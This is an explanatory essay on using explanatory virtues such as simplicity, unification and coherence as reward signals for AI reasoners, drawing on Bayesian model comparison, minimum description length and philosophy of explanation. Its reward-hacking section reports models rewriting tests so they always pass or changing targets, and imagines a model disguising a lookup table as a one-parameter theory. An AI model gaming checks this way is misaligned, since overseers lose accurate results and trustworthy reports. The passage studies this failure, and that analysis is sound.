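# Explanatory virtues as training signals for AI reasoners

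## What explanatory virtues are and how a virtue could train a model

Explanatory virtues are qualities, other than fit to the data, that make people prefer one explanation to another. The best known are simplicity, unification and coherence. An AI system learns from the scores its developers give its answers, but for some questions nobody can base the score on whether the answer came true. Developers could instead score an answer on how simple it is, how much it unifies, or how well its parts support one another. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way would learn to theorise better or only learn to get higher scores.

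### Explanations and theories

To explain something is to give the reason it happens, which an accurate description can leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species correctly in every detail and still explain nothing a biologist wants to know about how the bird develops or behaves. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 account defines an explanation as a valid deduction of the fact to be explained from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. Later accounts focused on causes or unification, and none has won general agreement. In this debate, a theory is a set of general claims from which one can derive particular facts, including facts nobody has observed yet.

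Suppose a student drops an iron ball, a stone and a wooden ball, and records how many metres each has fallen at four moments.

| Object | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron ball | 1.2 | 4.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| Stone | 1.3 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 19.5 |
| Wooden ball | 1.2 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 19.7 |

A lookup table could account for these readings by repeating the twelve numbers. Another option is a short law in which distance equals 4.9 times the square of the time. Rounded to a tenth of a metre, the law gives 1.2, 4.9, 11.0 and 19.6 for any object, so it matches seven readings and misses five by 0.1 m. The student could also patch the law with five special clauses. The iron ball falls 0.1 m further at 1.5 seconds; the stone falls 0.1 m further at 0.5 seconds and 0.1 m less at 2.0; the wooden ball falls 0.1 m less at 1.0 seconds and 0.1 m further at 2.0.

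The short law fits the existing readings worst. Predictive accuracy, which is how well a theory forecasts data that nobody used to build it, ranks the theories differently. The lookup table has no entry for 1.7 seconds or for a brass ball, so it cannot predict either. The patched law agrees with the short law about those cases, but it also predicts 19.5 m if the student drops the stone again and reads the distance at 2.0 seconds. If the missing 0.1 m came from a slip with the stopwatch, new readings will scatter around 19.6 m and the added clause will have made the forecast worse. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2026) writes in *Ockham's Razor* that scientists are familiar with this: a sufficiently complex theory can fit the existing data perfectly but often fails on new data.

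### Simplicity, unification and coherence

*Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas, 2017) lists twelve virtues, including fit to the evidence. Keas calls a theory simple if it explains the same facts as its rivals with less theoretical content, and unifying if it explains more kinds of facts with the same amount.

"Content" can mean how many adjustable numbers a theory has, which is one for the short law (the 4.9), six for the patched law and twelve for the lookup table. It can also mean the length of the theory's statement, which depends on the language, because the short law is short only in a notation that has a sign for squaring. Or it can mean how many things the theory posits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* uses "parsimony" for few kinds of things and "elegance" for short statements, although many writers use "parsimony" for both.

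Keeping the laws simple often conflicts with positing few things. Astronomers avoided complicating the laws of celestial mechanics by positing Neptune, an object no one had yet directly observed. The student could similarly keep the formula short by supposing that a draught near the ground held the stone up a little, but the explanation would then include one more thing. The number of things also depends on whether we count kinds or individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* gives the example of twelve rabbits ruining a lawn, which are many individuals but only one kind of animal.

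Unification favours the short law too, since one formula covers iron, stone and wood at every moment. Keas separates two ways in which Isaac Newton's physics improved on Galileo's account of falling bodies. First, it also explains how things would fall from a great distance, or towards an earth of a different mass. Keas calls this explanatory depth because it concerns the same phenomenon under changed conditions. Second, the same laws explain many phenomena other than falling, which is unification proper.

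| Theory | Fit to the twelve readings | Simplicity (adjustable numbers) | Unification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | Exact | Worst: 12 | None; every entry stands alone |
| Patched law | Exact | Middling: 6 | Partial; five clauses cover one reading each |
| Short law | Misses five by 0.1 m | Best: 1 | Best; one formula for every object and time |

Simplicity and unification agree in this table, but they don't always. Sober's example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see, in which each side can claim to have the more parsimonious theory. Sceptics explain each experiment by saying that the chimpanzees respond to behaviour, which both sides accept they can represent. Their opponents reply that this requires a different ad hoc story for every experiment, while a single hypothesis about mind reading would explain them all.

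Coherence is the hardest of the three to define. It requires the parts of a theory to support each other, while consistency requires only that they don't contradict each other. The patched law is consistent, but its parts lack this support, since the clause about the stone at 0.5 seconds gives no reason to expect the one about the wooden ball at 1.0. Keas treats such tacked-on clauses as a failure of coherence for this reason. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence in terms of probability. On his definition, a set of claims coheres if each is more probable given all the others than it is alone, so that for three claims P(A | B and C) > P(A), and likewise for B and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with a robbery. John was at the scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum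 in the bank the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but any two make the third more likely.

There is no agreed way to combine the virtues into an overall judgement. Mohammadian, in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, recounts Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists trade one virtue against another and that no algorithm dictates the choice. Positing the Higgs boson, for instance, improved the fit of particle physics but made it less simple. A rule favouring simple theories can concern what to believe or only which theory to work with, and the two need different defences. Bas van Fraassen holds that virtues such as explanatory power matter only as means to a consistent theory that agrees with observation. Mohammadian argues instead that scientific theorising aims at the best balance of virtues. If so, a reward for virtues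 would reward that aim directly. But Mohammadian confines the argument to theorising by people, and warns that virtues suited to human minds may not apply to machine learning.

### Loss, reward and reward models

A neural network has a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them. A training signal is any score that guides those changes. A score that measures error is called a loss, and training lowers it. If a network predicts how far objects fall, for example, its loss might be the sum of the squared differences between its predictions and the measured distances.

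In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward for each answer the model produces, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. In other fields somebody has to judge the answers, and human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every one that a model produces in training.

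Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that imitates the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Judges, who may be people or other AI models, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training fits those numbers so that the probability of a judge preferring answer a to answer b equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%, and if r(a) is higher by 2, it is about 88%. The main model then learns to produce answers with a high r, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

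### Four places where a virtue can enter

A developer can build a virtue into the learner as a prior, the probability it assigns to a theory before seeing the data. Sober credits Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys with applying this idea to simplicity. They proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should start with higher probabilities. When learning how balls fall, a learner with such a prior favours the shorter law before it sees any measurements, and gives it up only if the law fits them badly enough.

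The virtue can also be a term in the loss or the reward. If we measure each miss in tenths of a metre, square it and add up the results, the short law scores 5 and its two rivals score 0, where lower is better. If we then add a penalty of λ for every adjustable number, the totals become 5 + λ for the short law, 6λ for the patched law and 12λ for the lookup table. The patched law wins if λ is below 1, and the short law wins if λ is between 1 and about 159,000. Above that, the winner is a theory with no adjustable numbers, on which nothing ever falls. The designer therefore needs a way to choose λ. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike offered one in 1973, with a formula that estimates predictive accuracy from fit and the number of adjustable parameters. Programs that search for equations already use terms of this sort. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that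 many equations can fit the same data, and a preference for few and simple components breaks the tie.

Some virtues are hard to express as formulas, but a judge can assess them instead. A person or an AI model decides which of two theories is the better explanation, and a reward model learns to predict those decisions. This is the easiest way to reward coherence or unification in ordinary prose. However, it also rewards anything else that sways the judge, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, which Wang and colleagues list among the features that models learn to exploit.

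Lastly, a developer can use a virtue to choose among finished candidates. For example, the model writes twenty theories that fit about equally well, and the developer keeps the simplest. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it counts as training only if the developer then teaches the model to imitate the selected theories.

A virtue reward is a training signal computed from an explanatory virtue rather than from whether predictions came true. The reward term and the judge's rating can both be virtue rewards, and with either one the model learns to score as high as it can on the virtue.

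### Reward hacking

A reward is nearly always a stand-in, or proxy, for what the developer wants. Reward hacking, or gaming, is raising the measured score without achieving what the score should measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, counting only behaviour that increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true one.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task that makes the gap between a proxy reward and the true reward easy to see. The model must combine some given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another with the test that checks the answer, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never sees in training, is 1 if the arithmetic is right. Some models learned to rewrite the test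 so that it always passed, and others changed the target to a number they could reach. Both methods earned a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But when the researchers had models imitate about 15,600 worked solutions before reinforcement learning, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, one model that had not cheated previously ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems.

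A model could also game a count of adjustable numbers. It could join all twelve distances into one long constant, add a rule for reading off the digits, and present the resulting lookup table as a theory with only one adjustable number.

### Questions without a timely test

Khalifa and colleagues could catch the cheating because arithmetic is easy to check. Arithmetic questions are verifiable, meaning that people can check the answers by proof, execution, measurement or later events. If every question were verifiable, virtue rewards would be much less useful.

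*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria of success, with "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. The worst case for training is a fuzzy task on which human judges also make systematic errors, because their approval then no longer indicates that an answer is right. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. A reward model that imitated the physicists of 1880 would presumably have scored the aether highly. Physicists were able to correct the error because hypotheses in physics are fairly easy to test, and Bowkis and colleagues think that such correction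 works less well in psychology.

Training on answers that can be checked may hardly work in philosophy, where *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, describes the answers as generally unverifiable. Foundational theory can come long before any experiment that could test it, and forecasts about the distant future resolve too late to be used in training. People still want help with such questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman expected advanced AI to extend expert advice into fields that people now leave to subjective judgement, including history, philosophy and foreign affairs.

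There is a reason to reward explanatory virtues even where a model's answers can be tested. Posner and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to predict the paths of planets accurately without acquiring Newtonian mechanics. Rewarding prediction alone had produced something closer to a very good lookup table. Also rewarding simplicity or unification might push such a model towards the underlying law.

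Five views compete over what to do about this:

- Simplicity is evidence of truth, so a learner should favour theories that are short to state, for instance by the rule of minimum description length, which minimises the bits needed for the theory plus those needed for the data given the theory.
- Unification marks a good theory, so the reward should go to theories that derive many seemingly unrelated facts from few principles.
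- Coherence is enough to learn from, so a model can improve by bringing its own claims into mutual support, without anyone supplying the right answers.
- Only tested predictions should earn a reward, because a system can imitate any other quality without having understood anything.
- Virtues need calibration on questions with known answers, so developers should try out different weightings of the virtues where they can check the results and carry the most successful one over to questions where they cannot.

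## The view that simplicity is evidence of truth

The view that simplicity is evidence of truth holds that, of two theories that fit the data equally well, the simpler is more likely to be right, as well as easier to use. If so, developers who reward short theories are rewarding something close to accuracy, and they can do it before any of the theories' predictions can be tested. Arguments for this view from probability theory, coding theory and the theory of computation lead to much the same formula.

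### The Occam factor

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more probable the data were under one theory than under the other. Suppose one theory allows a reading to take any of 10 values with equal probability, and its rival allows any of 1,000, including those 10. If the reading is one of the 10, the first theory gave it a probability of 1/10 and the second only 1/1,000, so even odds become 100 to 1 in favor of the first. The probabilities a theory gives to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a theory flexible enough to fit almost anything can't have made any one outcome very likely. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, uses this arithmetic to support Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation compatible with the observations.

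The same thing happens with adjustable numbers. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) writes the probability of the data under a theory as its best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor", W = δx/Δx, where Δx is the range of values the theory allowed for its adjustable number beforehand and δx is the range still compatible with the data. Suppose the student with the falling balls allowed the constant in the short law to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the readings narrow it to a range of 0.1. The Occam factor is then 1/100. A rival theory with separate constants for iron, stone and wood has three such factors, and if the readings narrow each constant as much, their product is one in a million. To end up as probable as the short law, the rival needs a best fit that makes the readings 10,000 times as probable as the short law's best fit does, even if the student considered the two theories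 equally plausible beforehand.

The penalty also grows with the number of readings, because δx is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Quadrupling the readings halves the factor for each constant, whereas the penalty per parameter in Akaike's formula stays the same.

The weak point is Δx. If the student had allowed constants up to 1,000, the handicap of the three-constant theory would have been 100 million instead of 10,000, with the same formulas and readings. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a different objection in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011). He prefers to keep every part of a model and shrink the less useful coefficients towards zero. He allows that MacKay may be right at a deeper level, since a smaller coefficient takes fewer bits to write down.

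### Counting the bits

Lengths in bits can be converted into probabilities and back. A code gives each possible message a string of 0s and 1s, and a reader can tell where each string stops if no string is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. Kraft's inequality states that for any such code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the strings is at most 1. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Short strings are therefore scarce, and we can treat 2^(−length) as a probability. Conversely, an outcome with probability P gets a string of about −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 gets three bits.

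The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses this to compare theories. In its simplest version, as described by Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best theory H for data D minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the theory and L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) is the number needed to state the data with its help. If H is a law of falling, the second part lists only how far each reading misses the law.

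Suppose the student now has 64 readings, each of which takes 10 bits to write out.

| Theory | L(H), bits for the theory | L(D|H), bits for the data given the theory | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 640 | 0 | 640 |
| Short law | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Elaborate law | 150 | 130 | 280 |

The short law's total is 20 bits lower than the elaborate law's and 380 bits lower than the lookup table's. These differences can be converted to odds if each theory gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L(H)). Its probability after the data is then proportional to 2^(−L(H)) × P(D|H), which is 2 to the power of minus the total. The elaborate law makes the readings 2⁷⁰ times as probable as the short law does, but its prior probability is 2⁹⁰ times smaller, so the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million to one, in favor of the short law.

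More data could overturn the short law's million-to-one lead. If the student takes another 64 readings and both laws miss by about as much as before, the totals become 460 bits for the short law and 410 for the elaborate one, putting the elaborate law ahead by 50 bits. It would take the lead at about the 83rd reading. If the elaborate law had merely fitted errors in the first 64 readings, it would miss the new ones by more and might never catch up. Either way, the million-to-one odds assume that 2^(−L(H)) was the right prior.

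Grünwald treats MDL as a strategy of choosing simple models when data are few, and he considers it a mistake to claim that simple models are more likely to be true. In one of his tutorial's examples, the data follow an exponential curve plus noise, but the learner can only choose polynomials, none of which is the true law. As data accumulate, MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree, which come closer and closer to the curve. The preference for simplicity protects the learner from large errors early on, even though the truth has no short description in the learner's language. This justifies including a simplicity term in a reward for prediction, but it doesn't justify believing whichever theory scores best.

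Grünwald also thinks the simple version of MDL leaves L(H) too open to arbitrary choice, and that counting parameters doesn't fix this. Stevens' and Fechner's laws, which relate the intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels, each have two parameters. But when researchers generated four-point samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted them better in 67% of trials. "Refined" MDL therefore measures how many distinguishable patterns a family of theories can fit, and adds the logarithm of that number to the code length of the data under the family's best member. This removes much of the arbitrariness, but someone still has to choose which families to compare.

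Another version encodes each new observation using predictions learned from the earlier ones, without ever writing down the theory. The total code length therefore measures how well each observation was predicted from those before it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to neural networks. It estimated the size of a network's description by taking the total code length of the training labels and subtracting their code length under the fully trained network. On two standard labelled image datasets, the correlation between this estimate and the networks' error on new images exceeded 0.9. The result favours compression as a training signal, but the estimate depends on how well a network predicts labels it hasn't yet trained on, so it partly measures prediction.

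### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general form of the argument in 1964. Theories become computer programs, and the data become a string of 0s and 1s. The prior probability of a string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x on some fixed general-purpose computer, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Each term is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. The probability that the next symbol is a equals P(xa)/P(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs which continue with a. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) borrows the idea to rank hypotheses from language models.

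Suppose the data are ten zeros and only two programs matter. One prints zeros forever and is 20 bits long, and the other prints ten zeros and then ones and is 35 bits long. The shorter program has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of the longer one, so the next symbol is a zero with a probability of about 99.997%. The longer program stays in the sum, and if the next symbol is a one, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

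A strong mathematical guarantee supports this. A predictor's score is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each thing that happened, so lower is better. If the mixture includes the true law with a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, it must give any data at least 2⁻⁶⁰ times the probability that the law gives them. Its total score can therefore never be more than 60 bits worse than the score of someone who knew the law from the start, even after a billion predictions. Marcus Hutter, who has done much to develop the approach, writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that Solomonoff's prior solves the old question of how to choose prior probabilities, and in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* he defends it as superior to all other priors.

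### How many examples a short theory needs

Learning theory supplies a guarantee for finite data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a standard version. A learner sees n examples and chooses the shortest rule that agrees with all of them. If the true rule takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's rule is wrong on at most a fraction

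(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

of new cases. The required number of examples is therefore roughly proportional to k.

A rule that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases has a probability of at most e^(−εn) of agreeing with n random examples. There are at most 2^k rules of k bits or fewer, so the chance that any rule with that error rate agrees with all n examples is at most 2^k × e^(−εn). For a 60-bit rule, 924 examples are enough to be 99% sure that the error is below 5%. A 150-bit rule needs about 2,170. Searching a million times as many rules adds about 20 bits, which requires fewer than 300 more examples.

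The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, free of errors and drawn from the same source as the later cases, and that the learner can find the shortest consistent rule. It also assumes that someone fixes the language before seeing the data, and that the true rule is short in that language. Any language that meets these conditions will do, because the proof uses only the fact that few rules can have short descriptions. It would work just as well in a language that gave its shortest descriptions to rules we find bizarre, provided the true rule was among them.

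### Paying an agent for compression progress

An early virtue reward came from this line of thought. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent should store everything it observes, keep trying to compress the record, and receive a reward equal to the number of bits each improvement saves:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the length of the compressed record and both compressors work on the same history. An agent that replaced the student's lookup table with the short law would earn 640 − 260 = 380 bits. Dropping more balls would then earn it little, since the law already covers them.

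If the reward were for the compactness of the record rather than for the saving, an agent would stay in a dark room, where its history is highly compressible. A reward for surprise would keep it in front of a screen of random noise. Neither place allows further progress, so neither earns anything under Schmidhuber's rule. The first implementation, in 1990, rewarded prediction errors. Because this would have drawn the system to noise, a 1991 successor rewarded improvements in the predictor instead. In a 1997 version, two modules bet against each other on the results of experiments, which were then run to settle the bets, so the reward depended on tested predictions. Schmidhuber reports that curiosity rewards of this kind could also speed up the collection of external rewards.

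Schmidhuber acknowledges his main assumption, that an agent in any realistic world will predict its future better if it can explain its past better. Because the agent chooses its own data, it could presumably also earn the reward by producing elaborate patterns and then working out how to compress them, without learning anything about nature. This is a problem for anyone who wants the agent to do science, though Schmidhuber welcomes the fact that artists, who create new patterns, earn the reward in the same way as physicists, who discover them.

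### Grue and the choice of language

All these arguments measure length in some language, and an example that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955 shows how much the choice of language matters. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is green, so every one is also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first observed after the date will be blue.

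Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In English, "green" is simpler because "grue" needs a long definition that mentions a date. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", "green" needs the date: an object is green if it is grue and someone observes it before that date, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Neth (2022) makes the same point about computers in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. On a "gruesome" machine, the shortest program that prints ten zeros goes on to print ones, and Solomonoff's prior for that machine predicts a one next.

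Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that any theory can be stated as the single equation Ξ = 0 if Ξ is defined to combine all of the theory's equations. The philosopher David Lewis's trick predicate similarly compresses a theory into one word. Scorzato proposes counting only formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly, with ordinary error bars. This seems sensible, because scientists disagree less about what they can measure than about which words are basic. But a program that computed a reward from the text of a theory couldn't apply this restriction without information about measuring instruments.

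The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. Any general-purpose programming language can run an interpreter for any other. If an interpreter for language B takes c bits in language A, every B program can be turned into an A program at most c bits longer. The length of the data's shortest description, called its Kolmogorov complexity, therefore differs between the two languages by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a record of billions of bits.

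For a small data set, the choice of language can matter more than anything else. The short law beat the elaborate one by only 20 bits, while a one-kilobyte interpreter for translating between languages takes about 8,000. Grünwald concedes that the invariance theorem is not very informative about small samples. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the difference per symbol between two fixed languages vanishes as the data grow, but if we fix the data before choosing the languages, the difference "can be literally anything".

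Collecting more emeralds does not help either, because both hypotheses fit every observation until the date arrives, so L(D|H) is the same for both. The choice between them depends entirely on L(H), the part that varies with the language.

### Shortest descriptions and computers

Defenders can still appeal to the long run. Neth grants that the priors for different machines almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, so a bad choice of language should eventually stop affecting predictions. But nobody can compute these priors. No program can find the shortest description of every data set, because some candidate programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. A search may find a shorter description, but in general it can't establish that none shorter exists.

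In practice, a developer has to use an approximation, such as the shortest program found within a time limit. Neth argues that this undermines the appeal to convergence, using a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, the symbol that the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor never does better than guessing on that sequence, so every usable approximation has sequences on which it fails. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and Neth shows that they may then move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. The appeal to convergence therefore works only for an ideal learner that nobody can build.

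Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the 60-bit guarantee, even in the ideal case. The guarantee came from giving the true law some positive weight, and it would hold for any law with that weight, however long its program. Every predictor also favours short descriptions in some code, because any set of probabilities defines one. Advice to prefer simple theories therefore has no content until somebody chooses the code, and that choice is an assumption about the world. So a developer who picks a language for a simplicity reward has already decided which regularities the model will find easily.

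### No free lunch, and the reply from real data

The no-free-lunch theorems support a similar point about learning in general. In David Wolpert's version, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen yes-or-no cases right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. This is because for each labelling that makes a learner right about a case, another labelling differs only in that case and makes the learner wrong. So a learner that prefers simple rules does no better on this average than one that prefers complicated rules.

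Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, reply that the average is mostly over data sets unlike real ones. Almost all possible data sets are incompressible noise. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of a given length have a description even 10 bits shorter than themselves. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several real data sets, and on most of them the total, including the bits for the network, was well below the number needed to write the labels out. They also rearranged tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, and found that networks designed for vision still learned from them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer arithmetic formulas. Untrained networks with random parameters similarly favored repetitive strings.

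This is probably the best evidence for the view, because it concerns the world and not only the mathematics. It suggests that shortness in the languages people actually use is a useful guide to many kinds of data. But it generalises from data sets that people chose to collect, and using it to justify predictions assumes that the future will be compressible in the same ways. Goldblum and colleagues begin with David Hume's problem of how to justify such an assumption without circularity.

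Even when data are compressible, the shortest rule that fits them may be the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares models that read all of their earlier working with models that see only the current subproblem. In some training examples, an intermediate result equaled the final answer, and the first kind of model could learn to copy it. Copying can be a shorter rule than solving the problem, so a preference for simplicity selects it. The models that read all of their earlier working did well on new problems like those in training, but their accuracy collapsed when the working became modestly longer, while the restricted models remained accurate. This is consistent with the learning theorem, which covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. A theory about the distant future or conditions nobody has observed has to hold outside that source.

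## The view that unification marks a good theory

Unificationists would reward a model for connecting many seemingly unrelated facts, even if the connecting principles take a long time to state. Similarly, Posner and colleagues want AI systems to be built around a small library of reusable mechanisms, each of which accounts for many observations. An earlier program, the AI Physicist, had a step that merged separate laws into one. Deciding what such a reward should count has been difficult, because a theory that merely lists facts can easily appear to unify them.

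### Consilience

In 1847 the philosopher William Whewell argued that a theory gets its strongest support when people devise it for one kind of fact and then find it also fits another. He called this the consilience of inductions and thought that no false theory could achieve it. Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* connects the idea with Isaac Newton's argument about gravity.

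Suppose the sun attracts every planet with a force proportional to r^λ, where r is the distance and λ is an unknown number. Newton showed that a nearly circular orbit under such a force turns as a whole, so that the planet's farthest point from the sun shifts in each revolution by about

360 × (1/√(λ + 3) − 1) degrees.

If λ were −2.1, the shift would be about 19 degrees. Astronomers saw hardly any shift, so λ must be very close to −2. The same number determines how long each planet takes to orbit the sun. A planet on a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the sun in proportion to r/T². If that acceleration is proportional to 1/r², then T² is proportional to r³, and a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long. Johannes Kepler had found this rule decades earlier by comparing periods and distances, so Newton did not predict it. But without a single law of force,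 there would be no reason to expect the steadiness of one planet's orbit to be connected to the periods of the others.

### Counting the facts we have to accept

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that explanation is essentially unification. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists can use the laws of mechanics to derive how a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are related (the Boyle–Charles law), how fast gases diffuse (Graham's law) and how much heat it takes to warm them. People once had to accept these as three separate facts, but now need only accept that molecules obey mechanics. The same laws also yield the orbits of planets and the fall of bodies near the ground. Friedman concludes that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to take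 as given, even if the remaining facts are as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

Anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law, so Friedman counts statements that people could have sufficient grounds to accept separately. The joined statement still counts as four because each part has its own evidence.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that this rule excludes too much. *Explanation = unification?*, by Roche and Sober, sets out his argument. On Friedman's definition, a statement that splits into separately supported parts can't explain anything. But the Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics have separate evidence, and together they explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat. Roche and Sober repair the definition by requiring the derivation to depend on every term in the explaining statement. The two gas laws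 meet this requirement. "Roses are red and hydrants are red" still fails to explain why roses are red, because we could replace "hydrants" with any other noun and the conclusion would still follow.

Their own objection is harder to answer. Whether people have grounds to accept two laws separately depends on which tests they have done. If one scientist has tested the laws individually and another has tested only the theory that implies them, the theory explains the laws for the first scientist but not for the second. A reward based on Friedman's count would therefore depend on which tests had been done, even if the theory stayed the same.

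Roche and Sober also doubt that good explanations always unify. A rose and a fire hydrant are both red, but the right explanation gives each a separate cause. A model rewarded for unifying the two would get a higher reward by inventing a common cause.

### Counting patterns of argument

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a record of which sentences follow from which. One of its sentences might be "Organisms with two copies of A develop P", where A must be a gene variant and P must be a trait. On his account, the best systematisation of our beliefs derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible, provided the patterns are stringent, meaning that they tightly restrict the arguments that fit them.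 Kitcher gives no general measure of stringency and no rule for weighing it against the number of patterns or conclusions. He thinks real cases are usually clear enough without them, but a program that computed a reward would need both.

Stringency should rule out empty patterns such as "X, therefore X", which derives every accepted statement from itself but lets X be any statement. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) describes a more serious version of the problem, which Kitcher had recognised. We take a genuine pattern, list its conclusions, and replace it with "X, therefore X", where X has to be on the list. The new pattern is at least as stringent as the original and yields the same conclusions, but each fact on the list now explains itself.

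Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification*, therefore added a test that counts a unification as spurious if loosening the filling instructions would let the pattern derive any sentence. Gijsbers shows that this test wrongly passes some patterns and wrongly fails others. "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon" passes, because even with looser instructions it yields only sentences about things bigger than the moon. But "P; if P then Q; therefore Q" fails, although many good explanations have this form.

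The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem by using something like a score, which Gijsbers also describes. Adding a basic hypothesis lowers the score, and a complex hypothesis lowers it more than a simple one. Deriving an observation previously taken as given raises the score, but by less than adding a hypothesis lowers it, so a hypothesis that explains only one observation lowers the score overall. "X, therefore X" doesn't raise the score because we still take X as given. This is close to minimum description length, which favours a law only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. However, Schurz and Lambert don't specify exactly how much each change raises or lowers the score.

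### Measuring unification in bits

Myrvold supplies numbers. On his account, a theory unifies two facts if assuming the theory makes them carry more information about each other. The information that fact q carries about fact p, given background knowledge b, is

I(p, q | b) = log₂ [P(p | q and b) / P(p | b)],

and the degree to which a theory h unifies them is

U = I(p, q | h and b) − I(p, q | b).

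Suppose two facts each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent without the theory. Learning that one is true leaves the other's probability at 0.1, so they carry log₂(1) = 0 bits of information about each other. Under the theory, each fact still has a probability of 0.1, but they are either both true or both false. Learning that one is true now raises the other's probability from 0.1 to 1, so U = log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits.

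These bits count as evidence. If we measure support by the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies a theory's probability, it follows from Bayes' theorem that

support from p and q together = support from p + support from q + U.

In the example, neither fact alone supports the theory, because each is just as probable without it. But the two together have a probability of 0.1 under the theory and 0.01 without it, so observing both makes the theory ten times as probable as before. This argument doesn't assume that nature is simple or that unifying theories deserve a higher prior.

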